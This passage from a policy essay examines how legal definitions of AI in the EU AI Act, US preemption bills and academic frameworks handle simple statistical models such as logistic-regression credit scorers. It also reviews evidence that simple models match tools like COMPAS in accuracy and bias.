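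The weather network is harder to classify. The Commission excludes machine learning models that approximate complicated processes, such as turbulence or the physics of clouds, and feed the results into an established physics-based forecast. The network in the test case is probably AI, because it replaces the physics-based forecast and the Commission names deep learning as an AI technique. Its developer could argue that it is only a faster approximation of an established method. This argument would be stronger if the network's forecasts were no better than the old ones, because the Commission describes the excluded models as "maintaining performance". The classification has little practical effect, because weather forecasting is not itself on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

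The exclusions do not depend on the amount of computation or the size of the network. A large network could fall outside the definition because it is a component of a physics model, while a small network that forecasts rain by itself is covered. The exclusions remove some of the weakest systems, but the definition still covers both small language models and frontier models.

### Credit scoring by logistic regression

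Annex III of the Act lists AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) make clear that only an AI system can be a high-risk AI system. So if the 2025 guidelines are right to exclude a logistic-regression credit scorer from the definition, a bank that uses it has no high-risk duties for it, even though legislators put this use on the list.

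Whether the guidelines exclude regression depends on what "such as linear or logistic regression methods" refers to. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) treats regression as an example of a system that is not AI. ICCL reads the sentence more narrowly, as excluding regression only in the context of improving mathematical optimisation. On this reading, a tool that makes fitting a regression faster is excluded, but a regression that scores people is not. ICCL supports this with a later paragraph, in which the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve a system's computational performance with adjustments to its "decision making models".

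The wording is ambiguous. The narrow reading fits the heading and the examples, which are mostly about calculating something more efficiently. It fits less well with the statement that "those models" can infer, because "those models" seems to mean the regressions. Poretschkin finds the whole passage confusing, because regression generally has nothing to do with speeding up optimisation, while fitting any machine learning model is a kind of optimisation.

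The Act's history supports the narrow reading. The 2021 draft already listed credit scoring as high-risk, and its definition of AI expressly included statistical approaches. If legislators had later wanted to take the industry's standard method off that list, they could have said so.

Even on the broad reading, many credit scorers that use logistic regression would still count as AI. Before fitting the regression, a bank usually sorts each fact about an applicant into bands, such as ranges of monthly income. Poretschkin's two scorecards both use logistic regression, but their bands were chosen differently. In the first, a decision tree chose the bands from the data, with boundaries such as 3,332.5 and 3,920.5. In the second, people used summary statistics to help them choose boundaries of 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000. Poretschkin puts the first at level 3, where systems have the capacity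 to infer, and the second at level 1, where they may not.

The bank's staff can change the level by editing the bands. Merging two similar bands leaves the scorecard at level 3. If the staff replace all the tree's bands with their own, the scorecard drops only to level 2, because a program still chose which facts about applicants to use. Poretschkin considers it unclear whether level 2 is enough to count as AI. Using the staff's bands instead of the tree's can make very little difference to applicants. For the number of payments 30 to 59 days late, both methods produced the same three bands: none, one, and two or more. These bands get 8, −13 and −28 points on one scorecard and 8, −14 and −29 on the other.

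*What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) warns that excluding simple systems could allow regulatory arbitrage, in which a company escapes a law by changing a product's form but not what it does. The paper sees a particular risk when a rule-based system includes the results of statistical or machine learning methods. A finished scorecard is a good example, since someone can copy its points into an ordinary program that only adds them up. The paper proposes looking at "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity. That is closer to the reasons for regulating AI, but it raises the question of who needs the control, because a bank can change the numbers in a scorecard and an applicant can't.

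The definition can also affect what the public knows about such systems. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* reports Soizic Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana's concern that risky systems with fixed rules for scoring people or deciding eligibility could be left out of the EU's database. They could also be left out of any national register that borrows the Act's definition.

### Banks, guidance and courts since 2025

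Even after the 2025 guidelines, the European Central Bank's banking supervision arm noted in November 2025 that it was still unclear whether logistic regression is AI under the Act.

In an opinion of 13 March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026) asked the EU to expressly exclude linear and logistic regression from the high-risk category when banks use them for credit scoring. It argued that a limited and stable set of parameters fully explains how these models work, that the high-risk rules mainly address "black-box" systems, and that banks already face extensive supervision. The exclusion would not apply when a regression is part of a more complex AI system, so a scorecard whose bands come from a decision tree might not be excluded.

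This is a better argument than the Commission's, because it connects the exclusion to a purpose of the law. It also doesn't change the definition of AI. But a transparent score can still be unfair, and some of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those on the quality of training data, have little to do with opacity.

ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, wants to go further and remove regression from the definition of AI. Both requests concerned the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, and ABBL complained that the proposal left the definition unchanged. The EU adopted the package in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

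A rule based on purpose avoids some of these difficulties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) describe a credit score as a representation of a person's creditworthiness, whether it is a number, a ranking or a label. Under the draft, a credit-scoring system remains high-risk even if an employee must approve each result. Splitting the system into several parts does not change its classification either, because regulators are to assess the combination as a whole. The draft also distinguishes between purposes, so a system that only scores people for travel loans is not high-risk. But these rules apply only to AI systems, and the Commission refers readers to the 2025 guidelines to determine what counts as one.

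Defenders of those guidelines can point out that the European Commission calls them non-binding, says nobody should apply the definition mechanically, and accepts that no complete list of AI systems is possible. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also expects the vast majority of systems that meet the definition to have no duties under the Act. The law firm Linklaters' commentary *AI know it when AI see it* concludes that the guidelines at least give some assurance that many traditional computing systems are not meant to be in scope.

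These points limit the harm a bad example can do, but they also make the exclusions less useful. A regulator or court could still disagree with a bank that relies on the sentence about regression, and the bank could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If every system must be assessed individually, the definition also loses much of the precision and ease of use that Schuett says a legal definition should have.

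Data Protection Report advises companies to set aside obvious cases such as word processors, then check whether a tool's use is prohibited or high-risk, and only then ask whether the tool might fall outside the definition. It considers that last question hardly worth asking for prohibited uses, because other laws probably apply anyway.

The first cases at the Court of Justice are unlikely to settle whether regression counts as AI under the EU AI Act. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian dispute over an unpaid telephone bill. The customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86 of the Act, which gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions. A program that multiplies usage by a tariff follows rules that people wrote, so the court could decide the case without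 considering models that learn from data. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, found a second case and judged that neither could yet succeed under Article 86.

Another Bulgarian question bears more directly on the definition. A court there has asked the EU's top court whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The EU judges could answer by explaining what it means to infer, but they could also decide the case on the software's purpose.

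### VADER, a way of scoring definitions

The Commission tried to repair a definition by interpreting it. Bezerra and colleagues instead propose a framework for checking a definition's wording and revising it. They call it VADER, short for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation". It has six criteria, each with a label for definitions that fail it:

| Criterion | Label for failing it |
| --- | --- |
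| 1. Favours no sector of the market and names no technology that could become obsolete | critical risk |
| 2. Uses only unambiguous technical terms | revision needed |
| 3. Avoids subjective ideas such as intelligence or consciousness | revision needed |
| 4. Excludes work from fields outside computing, such as statistics and engineering | critical risk |
| 5. Excludes computing that is not AI | critical risk |
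| 6. Includes all AI techniques | revision needed |

VADER labels a definition "critical risk" if it fails criterion 1, 4 or 5, whatever else it gets right. A definition that fails only on criteria 2, 3 or 6 needs revision, and one that passes all six is "appropriate for regulation". VADER therefore always treats covering too much as worse than covering too little. That may suit a law that burdens every AI system, but under Schuett's standard the balance would depend on the law's purpose.

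Bezerra and colleagues compiled 41 examples to check criteria 4 to 6. Eight come from outside computing, including linear regression, logistic regression, the thermostat and the steam engine governor. Twenty come from computing but are not AI, such as databases, compilers and dashboards. The other 13 are techniques they consider sufficient to make a system AI, including supervised learning, evolutionary algorithms and language models.

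They scored six definitions, and none passed. Five received the label "critical risk":

- The OECD's 2019 wording fails criteria 4, 5 and 6. The 2023 revision repairs only the last of these, by adding content.
- The US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill of 2023, covers nearly any computation that serves as a basis for a decision. It fails the same three criteria as the OECD's 2019 wording.
- A British bill of 2023 fails criteria 4 and 5, and also criterion 3 because it refers to "cognitive abilities".
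- A Brazilian bill follows the OECD's 2023 wording and shares its faults. It also uses "AI agents" to mean people and organisations, which fails criterion 2.

Bezerra and colleagues gave the EU's AI Act their best rating, which was still "revision needed". They say that recital 12 excludes statistics, engineering and ordinary software. Their only criticism, under criterion 6, is that the Act names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches but no other AI techniques.

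This result is too generous by VADER's own standards. Linear and logistic regression are on the list of examples that a definition should exclude, yet both learn from data, which is how recital 12 describes machine learning. Bezerra and colleagues support their scores with a few examples, such as the thermostat, but do not report a result for each of the 41, which would have required them to address regression.

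The list also classifies regression inconsistently. It gives logistic regression as an example of statistics and supervised learning as an example of AI, but fitting a logistic regression to labelled records is supervised learning. Bezerra and colleagues draw on the statistician Leo Breiman, who distinguished two approaches to data. Some analysts assume that a process of a particular form produced the data and estimate its parameters, while others treat the process as unknown and look for whatever predicts well. A bank could use logistic regression under either approach and get the same scores. There is a similar overlap with language models, which are on the AI list, while n-grams, the word counts that the simplest language models use to write text, are on the non-AI list.

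Bezerra and colleagues recommend narrowing overly broad definitions by adding a list of techniques that only AI systems use. This would in effect restore Annex I without the statistical techniques. The list would give developers clearer guidance than the word "infers", but someone would have to keep it up to date, which fits poorly with VADER's own requirement that a definition not name technologies that could become obsolete.

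A legislature that adopted such a list would exclude the shop's sales forecast and, if it treats logistic regression as statistics, the credit scorer. Its law would still cover the weather network, both language models and a simple spam filter. None of VADER's six criteria concerns how powerful a system is.

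## When an over-inclusive definition does harm

A legal definition affects people only through the provisions that use it, and many of those provisions add a further condition. The OECD wording cannot separate weak AI systems from powerful ones, but a law that uses it may still do so through such conditions. VADER, however, treats any definition that covers ordinary statistics as a critical risk, whatever law it appears in.

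### Laws with a second filter

Let $D$ be the set of systems that meet a law's definition of AI, and let $F$ be the set of systems that meet a further condition, such as scoring people for loans. A duty that applies only to systems in both sets has the scope $D \cap F$. Let $P$ be the set of systems that the law's purpose gives reason to regulate. The duty is over-inclusive if $D \cap F$ contains any system outside $P$, and under-inclusive if $P$ contains any system outside $D \cap F$.

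Suppose legislators widen the definition, so that $D$ grows to $D'$. The duty gains only the systems in

$$(D' \setminus D) \cap F$$

Widening the definition adds to a duty's scope only the newly covered systems that also meet the further condition. A definition that starts to cover thermostats adds nothing to a duty on loan scoring, because thermostats don't score loans. If everything in $F$ also belongs in $P$, no definition can make the duty over-inclusive, because even one that covered every machine would only extend the scope to $F$.

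A narrow definition is riskier in such a law, because it can exclude systems that the further condition would rightly cover. The European Commission's treatment of regression may have excluded credit-scoring systems in this way.

Most of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI and are also put to certain uses. It bans some uses, sets requirements for a list of high-risk ones, and requires disclosure in cases such as chatbots. The Commission can therefore accept a wide definition and still expect the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems (2025 guidelines, paragraph 63). The weather network and the shop's sales forecast are not put to any of these uses, so the Commission achieved little by excluding simple averages from the definition.

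An over-inclusive definition of AI can do harm when the law's second filter doesn't exclude ordinary models. A law on AI "used in business", for example, has two filters, the definition and the business use, but it would still cover a model that forecasts sales.

### Schuett's alternative to the term AI

Schuett would go further and keep the term AI out of scope provisions. Schuett proposes that legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and name its causes, which can be technical approaches (how a system is made), applications (what people use it for) or capabilities (what it can do). Reinforcement learning is a technical approach, and one risk is that a program finds loopholes in its reward. Facial recognition is an application that threatens privacy and can be biased. The ability to act on physical objects is a capability, and only systems that have it can directly injure someone.

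Schuett grades each category against the same six requirements as existing definitions of AI:

| Requirement | Definitions of AI | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not over-inclusive | no | no | yes | no |
| Not under-inclusive | no | no | no | no |
| Precise | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Understandable | debatable | yes | yes | yes |
| Practicable | debatable | yes | yes | yes |
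| Flexible | yes | unknown | debatable | yes |

Defining AI by its application avoids over-inclusiveness best, because many laws aim to reduce the risks of one particular use. Defining it by capability works less well, because systems that share a capability, such as an industrial robot and a vending machine that can both move things, can carry very different risks.

Schuett recommends combining the categories, and gives the example of a law on law enforcement's use of facial recognition based on supervised learning. Each added condition can only narrow a law's scope, so combining them reduces over-inclusiveness but worsens under-inclusiveness. This law would not cover a police facial recognition system trained without labelled examples, even though that system could misidentify the same people. Legislators could prevent this by listing more techniques, but a complete list would be nearly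 as broad as a definition of AI.

Schuett thought that the EU's 2021 draft already followed a similar approach. The term AI was an "empty shell" in that draft, which the Commission presumably used for communication. The list of techniques in Annex I and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III largely determined what the draft covered. This reading fits the final Act less well, because legislators removed the list of techniques, so its scope depends more on the definition itself.

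One objection to Schuett is that laws are full of imprecise terms that courts manage to apply. Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree, and that "AI" is close to the extreme. Leaving the term to the courts would also only pass the problem to judges, who would have to develop a meaning case by case that met the same requirements. Schuett doesn't dispute that judges might do this better than legislators, and attributes the disagreement to legal tradition. Lawyers from civil law countries tend to prefer statutory definitions, while common law lawyers are more used to definitions that courts develop.

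This exchange is about vagueness, which is a different problem from breadth. A court can settle whether a borderline program counts as AI, but it has much less freedom to exclude a regression that clearly meets the definition. Legislators therefore can't rely on courts to narrow a definition that is clear but too broad.

Schuett's approach also needs adjusting for very general systems. A future system that matched people at a wide range of cognitive tasks would have no single application for a law to name. Schuett would have the law focus on capabilities instead, but doubts that anyone can define generality precisely enough. The law could name narrower abilities that might lead to such a system, such as repeatedly improving its own performance.

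### The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws

Some provisions have no second filter, or only a weak one. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It took its definition of AI from the federal statute that copied the OECD's 2019 wording. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out the other definitions:

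- An AI model is a software component that implements AI and uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to produce outputs from inputs.
- An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that operates "in whole or in part" using AI.
- An automated decision system is any computer process based on machine learning, statistics, data analysis or AI, if its output, such as a score, replaces a human decision or has a material influence on one.

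A bank's logistic regression would meet the last definition even if a court decided that it wasn't AI, because statistical modelling is enough.

When a law creates duties, a wider definition applies them to more systems. In this bill, a wider definition would have overridden more state laws. In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, Goodman (2025) thought the ban might cover state rules on algorithms for criminal sentencing, insurance premiums and school choice. It also seemed to cover a city's data-based rules for deciding which buildings to inspect first.

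Haykel estimated the risk to particular state laws, including these:

| State law | What it does | Would the ban void it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois HB 3773 | forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate | likely |
| Utah SB 149 | requires some disclosures when consumers deal with generative AI | likely |
| Texas HB 4 | gives people privacy rights, including an opt-out from some automated profiling | possibly |
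| Maine LD 1585 | restricts public bodies' use of facial surveillance | possibly |
| New Hampshire HB 1688 | forbids state agencies to use AI to manipulate or surveil the public | unlikely |

Haykel considered the New Hampshire law fairly safe because it doesn't seem to regulate AI in interstate commerce. Goodman was less confident that this condition would protect such laws. Texas was considering a bill that would make state agencies tell people when they were dealing with AI, and Goodman thought the ban would apply to it even though the bill had no obvious connection to interstate commerce.

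Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, accepted that the definitions were broad but pointed to the exceptions. States could still enforce laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions, so most laws on privacy, fraud and discrimination would survive. Courts might also read ambiguous text narrowly, because they often presume that Congress does not intend to override the states' traditional powers. Frazier and Thierer also defended the aim of the ban, arguing that small companies would struggle to follow fifty different sets of rules. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states.

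The exception for general laws gave states a second way to escape the ban, but the wide definitions that put more laws at risk also made the exception harder to use. Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its anti-discrimination laws for all automated decision-making systems that lenders use. But the ban also covered automated decision systems, which it defined to include anything derived from statistics. Hardly any lending software would have fallen outside that definition, so a law on all such software might still have singled out the systems that the ban protected. To be safe, the state would have needed a rule that also applied to human loan officers. If the ban had covered only neural networks, a rule on all lending software would have counted as general.

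Congress has overridden state laws more selectively before. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) compares the proposal with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which Frazier and Thierer cite as a precedent. That Act stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but states kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences. Because the Act overrode only particular kinds of regulation, Congress didn't need a narrow definition of an aeroplane.

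In the Senate, supporters of the ban reduced it from ten years to five, added exceptions and made it a condition of new federal broadband funding. Senators still voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, a result that the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) calls a dramatic collapse. The vote is weak evidence about the definitions, because critics also objected that Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state ones, and Goodman argued that the ban was probably unconstitutional.

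### State laws under the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would preempt, or override, state law more narrowly. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." They could still enforce general laws and regulate what happens once a model is in use.

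These conditions are a much stronger second filter. A state could still require a bank to explain why its credit scorer led it to refuse a loan, but it probably couldn't require the bank to check its past loan records for bias before training the scorer on them.

The first filter is still very wide. The draft defines an AI model as the parameters of a function that turns input data into "output predictions", if machine learning was used to calculate those parameters from training data. The definition sets no minimum size, so the eleven parameters of the flat-price regression qualify. The draft's main safety duties apply only to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Congress would create safety rules for a few very large models but suspend state rules on developing models of any size.

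Commentators disagree about how many state laws would be preempted. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the preemption sweeping. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which Congress had barred states from doing. By similar reasoning, a child-safety law for chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

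*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, from the newsletter Out of Control, replies that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". Most state laws regulate AI systems, such as chatbots and hiring tools. Companies can usually comply with these laws by adding filters, warnings or human review, without changing the model. The article accepts that a few laws arguably regulate model development, including the parts of California's AB 2013 that require developers to document their training data.

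This is a good reply to the claim that the draft would override most state AI laws. But the newsletter also calls the draft's definition of a model narrow, and points out that only a few companies develop cutting-edge models, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The definition covers far more than those models, so a bank that fits a logistic regression is also a model developer under the draft.

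That matters for some of the laws states want to keep. *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (Route Fifty, 2026) quotes a letter in which state lawmakers object that the draft would override laws on the development of "any AI model". One of their examples is legislation to stop developers from building AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers, which quite small predictive models can do.

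The sponsors could fix this by replacing "any artificial intelligence model" with "any frontier model", a term the draft already defines. This would also satisfy Bullock's principle that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the new federal rules. But the rules would be less uniform, because states could regulate smaller models differently. Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

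Two other provisions in the draft show that whether a wide definition does harm depends on how the law uses it. One requires a federal agency to design a template for documenting AI models. It defines those models in almost the same words as the 2025 ban, but the wide definition is harmless because the provision puts no duty on developers. The other would raise the maximum fine for bank fraud from $1 million to $2 million if the offender had "the assistance of artificial intelligence". It uses the federal version of the OECD wording, and that definition alone separates AI-assisted fraud from ordinary fraud. Someone who chose victims with a simple regression could face the same higher maximum fine as someone who used a frontier model to write convincing messages.

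### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems in general. It originally required companies that provide or use them to "ensure, to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. Apart from the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for research, the duty covered any system that met the definition of AI. If the flat-price regression met it, an estate agency that used the regression had to take steps to ensure its staff's AI literacy, even if no other duty in the Act applied.

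In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty from companies and giving the task to itself and the member states. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators instead kept the duty in a softer form. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the result lies between the voluntary version the Council wanted and the European Parliament's more prescriptive one.

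The change is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but they don't have to bring them to a particular level. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that in practice companies should document their training programmes but need not certify each employee's competence. Companies that use high-risk systems still have stricter training duties under another article.

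The amendment left the definition of an AI system unchanged, as the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke shows. Article 4 therefore applies to the same systems as before but requires less. Reducing what a broad duty requires is reasonable when there is some reason to cover simple systems too. For example, an estate agent who relies on a regression should know that it may be badly wrong about an unusual flat.

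### Compliance work, legal doubt and enforcement

Even a light duty creates work for companies that have to find out whether it applies to them. Suppose 100,000 companies use prediction software, 2,000 of them for a high-risk purpose, and a lawyer needs five hours to work out whether a company's software "infers". If the duty covers only high-risk uses, companies can check their use first, so only 2,000 need the lawyer, for a total of 10,000 hours. If the duty covers all AI systems, all 100,000 need the lawyer, for a total of 500,000 hours spent before anyone has reduced a risk. A company could save the lawyer's fee by assuming that its software is AI, which makes sense for a duty as light as Article 4 but would be expensive for a heavy one.

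Legal doubt about preemption does much of its harm to the people state laws protect. Haykel considered it unclear whether the Texas privacy law would be preempted, and Frazier and Thierer expected that words like "regulating" and "comparable functions" could lead to lawsuits. While a case is pending, a company may refuse to comply with the state law, and the state may hesitate to enforce it. So people can lose the law's protection for years, even if a court eventually upholds it.

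A broad definition can also spread enforcement thinly. An authority that inspects 500 systems a year at random would check one in four if it supervised 2,000 high-risk systems, but only one in 200 if it supervised 100,000 systems. A sensible authority would inspect the riskiest systems first, but it would then be applying its own selection criteria on top of the legal definition, which legislators never debated and companies might not know about.

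The EU has struggled to set up enforcement even for duties that have a second filter. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026), one reason legislators gave for postponing the high-risk rules was that member states were late setting up the national authorities. Authorities that start late are poorly placed to supervise a duty on every AI system, although the breadth of the definition didn't cause this delay.

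## Harm done by simple prediction models

Some researchers think a broad definition is justified despite its drawbacks in laws that protect people from unfair decisions. They argue that some harms come from how people use a prediction, regardless of how powerful the model is. In 2020, for example, after the pandemic had stopped secondary school exams in the UK, regulators used an algorithm to derive pupils' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. Senior civil servants resigned over it. O'Shaughnessy notes that the algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods but still had the bias problems that people associate with complex systems.

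### Renda and Engler's case for breadth

In early 2023, EU legislators were still choosing between the Commission's broad draft definition, which listed techniques in an annex, and the Council's narrower one, which covered systems that "infer" how to complete a task. In *What's in a Name?*, Renda and Engler (2023) argued for the broad definition. They saw clear evidence that rule-based systems create risks to safety and fundamental rights comparable to those from machine learning, though they accepted that a narrow definition would be preferable if only machine learning created significant risks of this kind.

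Renda and Engler point out that if nobody explains a decision, a linear regression is as opaque to a rejected loan applicant as a neural network. One wrong entry in the applicant's file can harm the applicant in even the simplest automated process, and examples of racial and gender bias in computer programs go back to the 1970s. They grant that more complex algorithms might cause such problems more often or make them harder to fix.

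A narrow definition also gives companies a reason to choose a technique it doesn't cover, even where machine learning would work better. A company could also train a model and then translate it into step-by-step code, just as someone could copy a bank's finished scorecard into an ordinary program. The final AI Act excludes only rules that people alone have defined, so the translated model should still count as AI. But a regulator who sees only the finished code would have to find out where it came from.

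Renda and Engler also expected a broad definition to create more legal certainty, because many products mix machine learning with hand-written rules. Some of the doubt shifts from whether a product counts as AI to whether its use is high-risk, which they concede will often be ambiguous. But a bank can usually tell more easily whether its software scores loan applicants than whether it "infers".

Their other two reasons look weaker today than the rest. They thought a broad definition would be more future-proof, but the version they defended depended on the annex, which the Commission would have had to keep updating. They also wanted the EU to stay in line with the OECD, but the OECD later adopted the word "infers" itself.

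Renda and Engler relied on the Act's list of high-risk uses to prevent a broad definition of AI from leading to over-regulation. The Commission expected the list to cover less than 10% of AI systems. They also proposed that an EU AI Office work with each sector's regulators to specify which techniques create high risks in which contexts. A regulator could then exempt a simple model from the rules for one use, and give reasons, without declaring that the model isn't AI.

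### Bryson on simple and complicated systems

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, criticised an earlier narrow draft in an essay for Wired in March 2022. In Bryson's view, companies that wanted to avoid oversight could switch to rules, decision trees or conventional software, while those that wanted the prestige and investment that come with AI could choose the most obscure architecture available and claim that it was "more AI". Either way, the law would influence the choice of technique for reasons unrelated to how well it works, which "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system". This passage is about narrow definitions, although the Hertie School, where Bryson teaches, summarised it as a warning against definitions that are too broad.

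The incentive to simplify is the more plausible of the two. Companies don't need a legal definition to benefit from AI's prestige, since some already market classic statistics as AI.

Bryson's main example of harm involves no prediction. The British Post Office trusted faulty accounting software over its branch managers, who had to cover losses that did not exist, and some of them went to prison. Even a definition that covers every prediction model is too narrow to prevent harm like this. Bryson wanted the law to cover any system that computes an action from its context, and to use the list of hazardous uses to select among those systems. The final Act kept the word "infers", which Bryson had given reasons to distrust in the essay, but Bryson (2025) calls the Act a "rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation*.

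### COMPAS and a model with two inputs

A company that avoids a law by simplifying its model loses little if the simpler model works about as well, which seems to be true of models that predict crime. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to IEEE Spectrum, it has assessed more than a million offenders since 1998.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with untrained people and with a tiny model. Each of 400 online workers read short descriptions of 50 defendants, from a pool of 1,000 in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race. About 20 workers judged each defendant, and their pooled answers were right 67%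 of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. Individual workers were right about 62% of the time.

Dressel and Farid then fitted a linear classifier to two facts, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It performed about as well as COMPAS, a tool that courts pay for and that collects 137 items about each defendant. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, called the study "highly misleading" and replied that most of the 137 items assess an offender's needs, while the risk score uses only six. That makes the difference in complexity much smaller, but the classifier still roughly matched COMPAS with fewer inputs.

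The small model also reproduced the tool's bias. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) recounts that ProPublica, a news organisation, analysed COMPAS scores from the same county in 2016 and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* points out that the two-input model showed almost the same disparity, although race was not one of its inputs. In Dressel and Farid's data, Black defendants averaged 4.95 prior crimes and white defendants 2.59, so any model that counts prior crimes will tend to give Black defendants higher scores. Part of the gap in prior crimes may come from how police make arrests.

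The developer of COMPAS replied to ProPublica that the tool ranked Black defendants by risk as well as it ranked white defendants, by a standard measure. ProPublica's claim and the developer's can both be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Which kind of fairness matters more is a question about sentencing and parole, and it doesn't change with whether the model has two inputs or 137.

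*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people and four datasets. Under conditions like the original ones, people were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and the researchers' own logistic regression 68%. In the other three datasets, people did clearly worse than the algorithms. For violent crime, COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time if they learned after each guess whether it was correct, and 60% if they didn't.

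Only 11% of these defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, so a rule that predicts "no" for everyone would also be right 89% of the time. Comparing how well each method ranks offenders by risk is more informative. In one dataset with fuller descriptions, the half of the offenders whom people considered riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison. The figure was 74% for an established risk assessment tool and 80% for the researchers' regression.

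Lin and colleagues' results weaken the claim that untrained people predict crime as well as algorithms do, but not the claim that simple models can match commercial tools. The best predictor in that comparison was a logistic regression, which a law exempting such models would not have covered.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison to test whether more data and more elaborate methods would help. They used a study that had followed US families since the birth of a child around 2000. Their data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

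In 2017, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been through an eviction. The teams saw the true outcomes for half of the families. The organisers held back the rest and used part of it for the final scoring:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is a team's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome among the families the teams could see. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

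The best submissions had an $R^2$ of about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means that the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. For an $R^2$ of 0.05, it is 2.5% smaller.

The organisers also fitted a linear or logistic regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the child's birth, and the outcome, or a closely related measure, when the child was nine. This benchmark was only slightly less accurate than the best submissions and more accurate than many of the others. The choice of method generally made little difference, and the teams' predictions were closer to one another than the best of them were to the true outcomes.

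A child-protection agency could use such predictions to choose which families to investigate. If the law exempted regressions, the agency could avoid the law's duties by using the four-variable model, and it would lose hardly any accuracy. A discrimination law should cover that model because it takes race as a direct input.

The experiment is limited as evidence because it measured accuracy, not harm, it covered six outcomes in one study, and the teams used the methods of 2017. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that the scores for different outcomes are also hard to compare, partly because 6% of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction while 21% had experienced a layoff. Newer models may do better, especially with richer records. But Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins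 of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded that the causes of the unpredictability may apply broadly.

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model is more accurate than a simple one before paying for it. A company that switches to a regression to escape the law may end up with a model that is just as accurate and easier to inspect. But the exemption still harms the people the model scores, because they lose any right to notice, explanation or appeal that the law would have given them.

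### Australia's Robodebt scheme

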